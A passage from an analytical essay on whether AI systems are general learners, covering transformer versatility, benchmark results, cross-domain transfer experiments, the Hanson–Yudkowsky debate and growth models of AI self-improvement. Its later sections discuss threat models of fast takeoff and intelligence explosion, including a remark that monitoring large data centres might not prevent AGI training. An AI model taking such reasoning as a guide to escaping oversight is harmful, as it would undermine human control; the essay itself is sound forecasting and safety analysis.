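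Nothing in this procedure refers to grammar, harmony or arithmetic. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI used nearly the same design as its text model GPT-2 for MuseNet, which learned to compose from files listing the notes of existing pieces, and for Image GPT, which learned to complete pictures pixel by pixel. In 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3, a larger successor of GPT-2, 164 short programming problems, and it solved none. A smaller network of the same design solved 29 percent after further training on public Python code, so the improvement came from the content of the training data.

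The specification of such a learner can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published a program that reproduces GPT-2 in about 600 lines of Python, half for the network and half for training it. The program relies on large software libraries, but these handle calculation, not language. Its shortness is the best evidence so far for step 5 of the versatility argument, that a general mechanism may be simple to specify. The finished network is complex, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million connection strengths, and it gets their values from text.

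Specialised design still helps when data are scarce. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut photographs into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. The transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks, which have assumptions about images built in, after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. Enough data can replace some specialised design, so a machine's success with that much data doesn't show that the brain manages without such design.

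### Mathematics and programming in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems. Epoch AI has since declared the set too easy to separate the best models.

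For programming, the evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at about an hour. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

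Test scores can overstate what a system works out for itself. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. New results are harder to explain this way. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. OpenAI warned that the unchecked manuscripts could contain errors, and mathematicians will have to judge how important the results are. But if many of them turn out to be correct and important, AI systems have begun to add to the cultural content they learned from.

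### How much text a learner needs

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 110,000 times the 100 million words a child might hear by the age of 13, and many children hear far fewer.

Part of this gap exists because the models learn more than most 13-year-olds, including contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. The gap is much smaller for grammar alone. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, organised by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, teams trained models on at most 100 million words. The winning models went through the same text many times and outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, but they could not have done a 13-year-old's schoolwork.

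Children also see, touch and ask questions. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a simple network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with what people said nearby, and it learned to match many common words to the right pictures. But sight can't be the main explanation, because children born blind learn to talk and do mathematics. Asking questions and acting on the world may matter more, and a model can do neither while learning from text alone.

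Evolution may account for some of what remains, but it can't have stored anything like the models' knowledge in the genome. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion connection strengths, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 20 times the genome's maximum capacity. Evolution could have supplied better inductive biases, which take little space and let a child generalise from far fewer examples. The comparison suggests that people have such biases and current AI systems lack them, but it doesn't show whether these are a few broad assumptions or hundreds of specialised ones. An artificial learner that needed only a child's experience would be much stronger evidence for the versatility argument than a transformer is.

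### Attempts to remove human content

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in October 2017, learned Go without using any human games. It started with random moves, played itself, and trained its network to predict the winners and the moves that its search procedure selected. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

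Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as support for his side of the debate with Hanson, because the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. Hanson answered that this was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without content. His answer is fair, because Go has simple rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and the programmers supplied those rules. The network also had a convolutional design suited to a grid. AlphaGo Zero learned without teachers, but it needed far more practice than people do. It played 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing ten a day over 1,300 years.

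Later game programs had mixed success without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating human games of StarCraft II, in which players see only part of the map. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing itself, but its designers chose to reward it for things such as collecting gold.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried a similar approach with language models. A single model both sets and solves problems. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out whichever part is missing, by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples.

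The model earns a reward for correct solutions and another for setting useful problems. If *s* is the share of attempts that solve a problem, the reward for setting it is

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A problem the model solves in one attempt out of four therefore scores 0.75, while an impossible or trivial one scores zero. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

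This worked well for the model Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, whose average score on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average for mathematics and programming was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

But the "zero" in the title refers only to the practice problems. The model had already read trillions of tokens of human text and code, and the benefit of practice depended heavily on the starting model. When Zhao and colleagues used the same method on Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics, its average mathematics score rose only from 3.4 to 6.8 percent. A network with random connections would almost never write a program that runs, so it would have few if any problems to learn from. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because even random legal moves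 lead to a finished game.

### Whether skill spreads

Chess and violin lessons do little for children's mathematics. If training an AI system on one subject improved its performance in many others, that would be better evidence of a general mechanism.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. They expressed each model's average relative gain on other tasks as a percentage of its gain in mathematics, so a model that improved by 50 percent in mathematics and 10 percent elsewhere would score 20. Most models that improved in mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other areas, and some got worse in those areas.

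The team then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated complete solutions written by a stronger model. The other learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
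|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Training by imitation improved mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but it damaged several other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that it also changed the network's internal activity and word choice much more. Reinforcement learning builds on answers the model can already produce, so there is less need to change the model's other behaviour.

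Some of the gains may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. A model that solves 60 percent of a set of competition problems should be able to answer more than a tenth of simple questions about a conversation, so a score that low may partly reflect badly formatted answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a test that largely avoids this problem. After reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples to mathematical claims, a model improved from 83 to 88 percent on school mathematics, where it already formatted its answers correctly. Imitation alone left it at 82 percent. The gain is real but small, and both tasks are mathematical.

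In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller Qwen3 model, each on one of four subjects. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and there were 36 kinds of puzzle. The next table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
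| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on problems about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but training on mathematics did little to improve its logic. If training had strengthened one general reasoning ability, the gains should have been more even. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had read a lot of mathematics before the experiment, so almost any practice helped it use that knowledge better. They suggest it had read much less about logic problems and puzzles, so it had to learn these from examples.

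Other experiments fit this explanation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that, among six subjects, mathematics, programming and science benefited most readily from training on the others, and that all three are common in the text on which models are first trained. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did, provided that another model scored the answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues report that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved by 21 points on a standard test when rewarded at random, compared with 29 points when rewarded for correct answers. Models from other families gained little from random rewards.

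Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the Qwen model must have had most of that ability already. Much apparent transfer may therefore be better use of what the model had absorbed from human writing. This favours the cultural-content reply, although most of these experiments used small Qwen models and the largest systems may behave differently. But some transfer seems real, since puzzle practice raised logic scores by 12.8 points even though the model had probably read little about either.

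The order of training matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell by 12.9 points. An algebra course doesn't usually make students much worse at chemistry, although people forget things too. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing each subject partly by how much it helps the others, which would be unnecessary if all subjects exercised the same skill equally.

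### One ability or many

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as people do. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different tests and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports that a single statistical factor accounted for about half of the variation in the scores behind an index of 39 tests.

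The post gives two possible explanations, both of which would produce similar correlations in performance across tasks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them.

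Differences in release date make the correlations harder to interpret. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, because its developers had more computing power, more data and better methods. Scores on different tests can therefore rise together without one causing the other, as a child's height and vocabulary do. Epoch AI acknowledges that tests covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason.

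A weaker second factor gives some support to the contingent explanation. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it, doing relatively well on tasks such as operating a computer and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics, which matched Anthropic's apparent priorities at the time. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another 2023 study that found only one.

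Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training, to find out whether their scores still follow the general factor. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is close to such a test. It puts the player into small game worlds without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. At release, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent, although models of that period were already very good at mathematics and programming. This gap suggested that the general factor depends on what models have been trained to do.

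By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. The foundation uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it treats all companies' models alike. The Provider Adapter harness also used features that OpenAI had designed for managing long records of earlier steps. Both results are from the same day, so the 37-point difference reflects the tools around the model rather than progress over time. A learner can depend heavily on such tools, as a pupil depends on paper for long multiplication.

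The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months is still striking. General improvement could explain it, but so could practice on similar games, because developers knew the style of the test even if its hidden games were new to their models. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the scores alone.

### Skills bought one at a time

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that AI companies' spending shows how poorly their models generalise. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that companies pay for special training in using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to practise using every program they might need. He argues that if the models were close to learning as people do, the special training would be a waste of money.

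Patel's example is a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this with suitable training. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that her job contains hundreds of such tasks, so training a model separately for each one would cost too much.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such training for Epoch AI's newsletter. A typical "environment" is a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program, with tasks that are scored automatically. A simple website copy costs about $20,000 and an elaborate one up to about $300,000, while single tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make, but training on them doesn't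 transfer as well to other abilities, which agrees with the experiments on Qwen models.

This spending is good evidence that transfer is too weak to give companies everything they want to sell, but it doesn't show that transfer is absent. Hospitals train surgeons in particular operations, even though surgeons are general learners, because mistakes can do serious harm. Patel considers a similar objection, that it is more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it on the job. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for the many skills that are specific to one company.

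### Scoring the predictions from 2008

In 2023, a blogger compared the predictions in the published Hanson–Yudkowsky debate with what had happened, and judged that Hanson had done a little better overall (*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*).

| Question | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Is typing facts into a database by hand a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
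| Will AI systems share what they have learned easily? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Will improvements in one project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Does the right architecture make human content unimportant? | Unclear, perhaps leaning towards Hanson, who said no |
| Will simple architectures generalise widely? | Neither made a clear prediction |

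The first row shows that Hanson was only partly right about content. He thought AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts and logical rules by hand. He was right that the systems needed a vast amount of content, but wrong to expect much from entering it by hand. One commenter argued that his enthusiasm for Cyc shows he would not have expected a simple network to learn so much from predicting text.

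The last row matters most for the versatility argument. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had claimed in the debate. The blogger found no clear prediction of this kind in the text. Yudkowsky did say that perhaps ten insights, or only one or two important ones, separated AI from human ability. But a system that needs few insights can still have a complicated design, as rockets do.

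Commenters disagreed most about sharing between systems. The blogger noted that engineers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their connection strengths. Critics replied that averaging works only if the networks share an early stage of training, and that companies usually train new models from the beginning. Sharing has since become common in a different form. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its R1 model, to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, which became much better at reasoning. This supports Hanson, although Huan and colleagues found that such imitation can damage other skills. The critics are still right that one network can't simply use another's connection strengths.

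They also disagreed about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. One commenter defended his emphasis on ideas, arguing that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's methods than with today's machines. The reply was that algorithms became about 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in a single training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Spending has kept growing since, and Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

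Another commenter gave Yudkowsky the advantage on very general architectures and Hanson the advantage on computing power, investment and content. The commenter favoured Hanson on content because the most useful systems imitated human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. That description was fair in 2023 but is less accurate now that models learn partly from their own attempts and produce new proofs, so Yudkowsky's position on content looks somewhat better. However, all of these models still start from human text.

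### An experiment that would separate the claims

Both sides can cite the same systems because they are explaining different things about them. A transformer has no part designed for algebra, which fits the versatility argument, but it learns algebra from an enormous body of text, which fits the reply. Every successful model has had both a general design and a large body of training text, so examining a finished model can't separate their contributions.

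Researchers could remove one subject from a model's training text. Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it would arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A subject whose answers a computer can check would be easier to study. For example, researchers could remove all algebra and train several copies of the same network. One copy would get only problems and a program that checks its answers. A second would also get one textbook, and a third would read everything people have written on algebra.

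If the first copy worked out algebra and caught up with the third, human content would matter much less than claimed in the reply. If it failed but the copy with one textbook caught up quickly, the network would be a general learner that still depended on culture, as students do. If even the textbook were not enough, the network's apparent versatility would come mostly from the volume of text. Repeating the experiment with networks that have specialised parts, such as parts for handling quantities or tracking objects, would show whether these reduce the need for human content.

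The experiment would be expensive and difficult to control. Algebra appears in physics books, computer programs and recipes for scaling up a cake, so removing it would also remove much else. A model trained only on writing from before 1911 would have far less training text than a modern one, and might fail for that reason alone. The researchers would therefore need a control model trained on an equally small amount of modern text.

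## Whether a simple general mechanism means a fast takeoff

If researchers wrote a short program that could learn any school subject from one textbook, as a good student can, it would show that a general learner can have a short specification. That is most of what steps 4 and 5 of the versatility argument try to establish. Step 6, the claim that AI may then improve abruptly, also requires that a few discoveries are enough to reach the mechanism, that AI systems stay narrow until they have it and can then work in every science, and that existing computers are fast enough to make it powerful immediately. Most versions of the argument also require the system to speed up the research that improves it.

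### How a simple idea arrives

If only a few discoveries separate researchers from a very valuable technology, at least one of them should bring a lot of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls this the "one algorithm" argument and compares it with the history of technology. The group measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. In 2007, for example, chess programs made a bit over five years' progress at once. Jumps of more than ten years seem rare, as the group had confirmed only about five and knew of several other likely cases.

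People have invented many simple things, so if simple inventions usually caused large jumps, there would be more jumps on record. AI Impacts therefore considers the argument weak. It would change its mind if there were a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps that it had missed in its search.

This is a good reason for doubt, but it is hard to turn into a probability because nobody knows how many inventions to divide the five by. The count also leaves out gradual acceleration. If each improvement came a little sooner than the last, AI could change the world very quickly without any jump.

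Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where people can make a lot of money. He lists exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented many years earlier. He also points out that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, has carried a $1 million prize for years. The proof might be elegant, and its absence so far doesn't show that it must be complicated.

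This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a simple mechanism would already have been found. A difficult search delays the discovery without making its effects more gradual. But the first version of a simple idea may work badly. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, its first commercial success, and that companies spent most of that time building larger versions. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, even though it took many years of research to make them as good as they are.

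### A small change in brains, a vast change in power

The main evidence that general ability arrives suddenly comes from human evolution. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only about six million years ago, and the two species' brains still have much the same anatomy, but only humans build telescopes. If a small biological change made that much difference, a small change to an AI system might do the same.

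Yudkowsky used this analogy cautiously in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), writing that the record "lightly suggests" a threshold beyond which a mind becomes far more powerful. He noted that several million years was long enough for many complex adaptations, and that evolution can't have added one missing part to an otherwise complete machine, since every ancestor needed a working brain.

About a week earlier, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky 2008), he had guessed that many improvements followed from one another. Understanding other individuals might have helped our ancestors to understand themselves, which made language possible. Language led to politics, in which those who could outwit their rivals had an advantage. If this guess is right, the analogy gives little support to the idea that one discovery could cause a takeoff, because AI researchers might have to find a series of improvements.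 They could still find them quickly if each improvement made the next easier to find.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued more from the pace of evolution than from a threshold. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce as they approached the human level. Brains also grew, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that extra tissue had become more worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved. He did not think this growth showed how much intelligence a given amount of tissue provides.

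Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano answered the analogy with human evolution in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, arguing that evolution was hardly selecting for technology or science at all. An ape that was slightly better at passing on knowledge barely benefited from it, since most of the benefit went to its group and to later generations. Small changes that would have made apes much better at building up technology could therefore remain unused for millions of years. When selection finally produced such changes, they made our ancestors enormously more powerful.

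AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness continually. If a small change would make today's systems much more useful, someone will probably make it soon, so the first AGI should have predecessors that are almost as good. AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that breeding animals for human-like success could probably have produced some with chimpanzee-sized brains that did what people do, somewhat less well.

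The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that developers can also miss simple and powerful changes for a long time. If the whole field is looking in the wrong direction, computers will have become faster by the time someone finds such a change, so it will have a large effect. He also imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. On Christiano's view, their progress would be much smoother than human evolution was. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as uneven, because the beginnings of culture may be of little use to a species that is not already close to human in other ways.

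Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano with the example of a student who learns a lot of physics before taking up abstract algebra. The student picks up algebra unusually fast because of the mathematics learned along with the physics. A chart of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, although the student had been learning steadily and hadn't been trying to learn algebra until then.

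Christiano's objection has held up well for language models. Companies have sold a long series of them, each somewhat more useful than the last, and they pay to train them on particular skills that customers want. Ngo's reply applies better to designs that hardly anyone is developing, because nobody is selecting those designs for usefulness.

### Crossing the human range

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger forecasts that AI will quickly overtake human scientists, and he cites Go as support. Within a year, AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best. He also argues that an AI could surpass people in several ways, such as speed, mathematical ability or the number of copies, and that any one of these advantages might be enough, so an AI would have to lack all of them to stay at the human level for years.

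This argument is more convincing about where AI will end up than about how quickly it will get there. An AI's advantages, such as speed, needn't arrive at the same time as its scientific ability. Computers have been faster than people at arithmetic since the 1940s, and speed can make up for poor judgment. A system that tests a thousand bad ideas while a scientist tests one good one might be roughly as useful as the scientist for some time.

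Katja Grace (2015) shows in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* why the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will cross the human range of intelligence quickly. She is responding to another argument for a quick crossing, which is that a slow learner's brain has nearly the same design as Einstein's, so the human range must cover a tiny part of all possible intelligence, and AI should pass through it in no time.

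She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one, so repairing it might take an afternoon. Someone whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest rocket car might need two centuries of engineering to match the fastest, even if they expect to do it soon.

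Human brains could differ in a similar way. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the amount of variation depends on how often they arise and how strongly selection removes them. We could then infer almost nothing from that amount about how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace accepts that the argument from similarity would be stronger if the variation had other causes.

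The history of games supports Grace's caution. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat a human player in a chess tournament, but computers took another thirty years to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Progress in Go was faster only between the level of a weak professional and that of the champion, which is a small part of the human range. But her reply does not refute Bensinger, whose forecast doesn't depend on people having similar brains.

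### Whether the computers are already fast enough

If existing computers have more power than a general mechanism needs, its discoverers won't have to wait for better chips. AI researchers call this surplus a *hardware overhang*, and Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it was large. His *Hard Takeoff* compares neurons, which fire perhaps 100 times a second, with processors that run two billion cycles a second. A brain can take at most about a hundred sequential steps a second, so Yudkowsky suspected that much of its parallel activity only makes up for its slowness. He also noted that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

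Counting operations per second is a fairer way to compare a processor with a brain than objecting, as one commenter did, that a processor does only a few things in each cycle while billions of neurons work simultaneously. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each carries about one signal a second, it performs roughly 10^14 simple operations a second, about as many as a fast gaming graphics card can do. At ten signals a second, matching it would take ten such cards. Memory may be a bigger obstacle, because storing the strength of each connection in one byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times as much as one card holds.

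Byrnes guesses that one such card could run an AGI at human speed and also train it from scratch. If he is right, most of the brain's connections must be redundant or store very little. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train an AGI, and governments could not prevent this by monitoring the largest data centres.

Bensinger adds that it takes far more computing power to find a capable AI than to run it. Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as generating one. The computers that trained a Llama 3.1 model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore, in principle, generate 45 trillion with the same calculation. That is about as many words as 1.8 million people would produce by talking for eight hours every working day for a year.

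Copying an AGI doesn't by itself create a jump in capability. AI Impacts compares AGI with a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers but replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copies of an AGI would likewise replace copies of its predecessor, so the change would be large only if the predecessor was much worse. In that case, the jump would come from the discovery, and copying would make it larger.

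The group also doubts that easy gains from hardware would remain unused until AGI arrived. Developers who can improve a system by adding computers will do so early, and AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars doing this. A large hardware overhang is therefore more likely for an algorithm that the companies are not using.

### An algorithm from outside language models

Byrnes expects AGI to come from an algorithm of that kind. Like Cannell, he thinks the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm. He argues that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and will never be able to found a company and grow it into a large one without human help. He expects that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the brain's method.

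He thinks it will be hard to get such a system to do anything impressive, but easy to go from there to superintelligence, meaning an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimates that this second step will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years, and says it might happen in a single training run. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

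His reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, so they become useful quickly but can't easily go far beyond human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, did in board games. A little more research and practice would then take it further.

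This version does not need the AI to improve itself. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort spent improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect language models to take off generally think both will rise, but optimisation power will rise faster. Byrnes thinks the new algorithm will have low recalcitrance, so a small team of human researchers would be enough to improve it quickly.

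A two-year takeoff is too long to count as fast, but it would differ from a typical slow takeoff because he expects it to hardly affect the world before the end.

Christiano might answer that speed, size and copying will improve before AI reaches the human level, and will make up for its weaknesses until then. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff still needs some obstacle that takes years to remove, and he can't think of one that would allow impressive results but prevent superintelligence. That is a reasonable challenge, but engineers often discover an obstacle only when they reach it. In 2005 a driverless car completed a 132-mile course through the desert, but the public couldn't order a ride without a driver until fifteen years later, and then only in part of one American metropolitan area.

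The commenter with the 30-page guide also suggested that researchers could combine the new algorithm with language models, which would make the transition smoother. Similarly, Alexander thinks that if language models stop improving, the leading companies will try the alternatives they already know about, and progress will continue from the same level at the same rate. However, he says the companies could immediately give a new method enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. This partly supports Byrnes, because it would remove one of the delays that made the transformer's rise gradual.

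Recent progress has made Byrnes's position somewhat harder to defend. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, from February 2026, he said he no longer describes language models as heading for a plateau, and that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can do. He still thought they struggled in areas no human had explored. If the mathematical manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 contain important new results, they will count against that claim. A brain-like algorithm might still be possible, but the more language models can do by the time one appears, the smaller the jump it can cause.

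### AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky gives self-improvement a larger role than Byrnes does. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better machine, which could do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of his pile of uranium and graphite. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have faded.

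Yudkowsky uses the reactor to ask how much further improvement each improvement in an AI would bring. He doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium.

Yudkowsky describes three possible answers. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. Suppose a million units of work add log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, units of ability to do more work. Using all 1,000,020 units in the next round adds only 0.00003 units more than the first round did. In an "intelligence combustion", which he associates with Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it doubles every one to twelve months. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI uses its gains to improve its software and get more hardware so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

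Economists who study innovation use a growth model that makes these possibilities easier to compare. Let A be the level of the AI's software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. With suitable units,

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here λ is the return to effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is β, so doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If AI does the research, and its effort is proportional to its software level, A can replace R:

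growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The table shows the results for other values of β, assuming that λ is 1, hardware stays constant and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.62 | 2.6 years | 5 days |
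| 0.7 | × 1.23 | 4.7 years | 8 weeks |
| 1.0 | × 1.00 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.3 | × 0.81 | 30 years | 6.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. If β is 0.7, the model predicts infinite growth after 5.3 years, though physical limits would prevent this. Society would have a few years of warning, but the last few doublings would come too quickly for it to adjust.

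In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would almost certainly either peter out or explode, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The table suggests that a much wider range of returns would produce a gentle takeoff, since any β between 0.7 and 1.3 puts the thousandfold improvement between 5 and 30 years after the start. One reader similarly objected that the growth rate could take any value and that Yudkowsky had not estimated it.

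The starting speed matters as much as β. If the first doubling took a month, all the times in the table would be twelve times shorter. Even with β at 1.3, ten doublings would then take two and a half years. Byrnes's forecast is mostly about this starting speed, so it doesn't depend on self-improvement.

Yudkowsky conceded in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008) that feedback is often not enough and that most AIs would not take off. He gave the example of compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. A compiler can optimise its own code and become faster, but the faster version makes the same optimisations, so running it on its own code again makes it no faster.

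In the posts he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson gave Douglas Engelbart's team as an example of feedback that fell short. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computer tools could help their makers build still better tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's tools helped people think but could not replace them, and his team did not grow as the tools improved.

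### What generality leaves open

Generality has some effect in the model because an AI that can learn any subject can learn to do AI research, so research effort can rise with A. If a fixed number of people did all the research and β were 0.7, each doubling of A would reduce the growth rate to 62 percent of its previous value.

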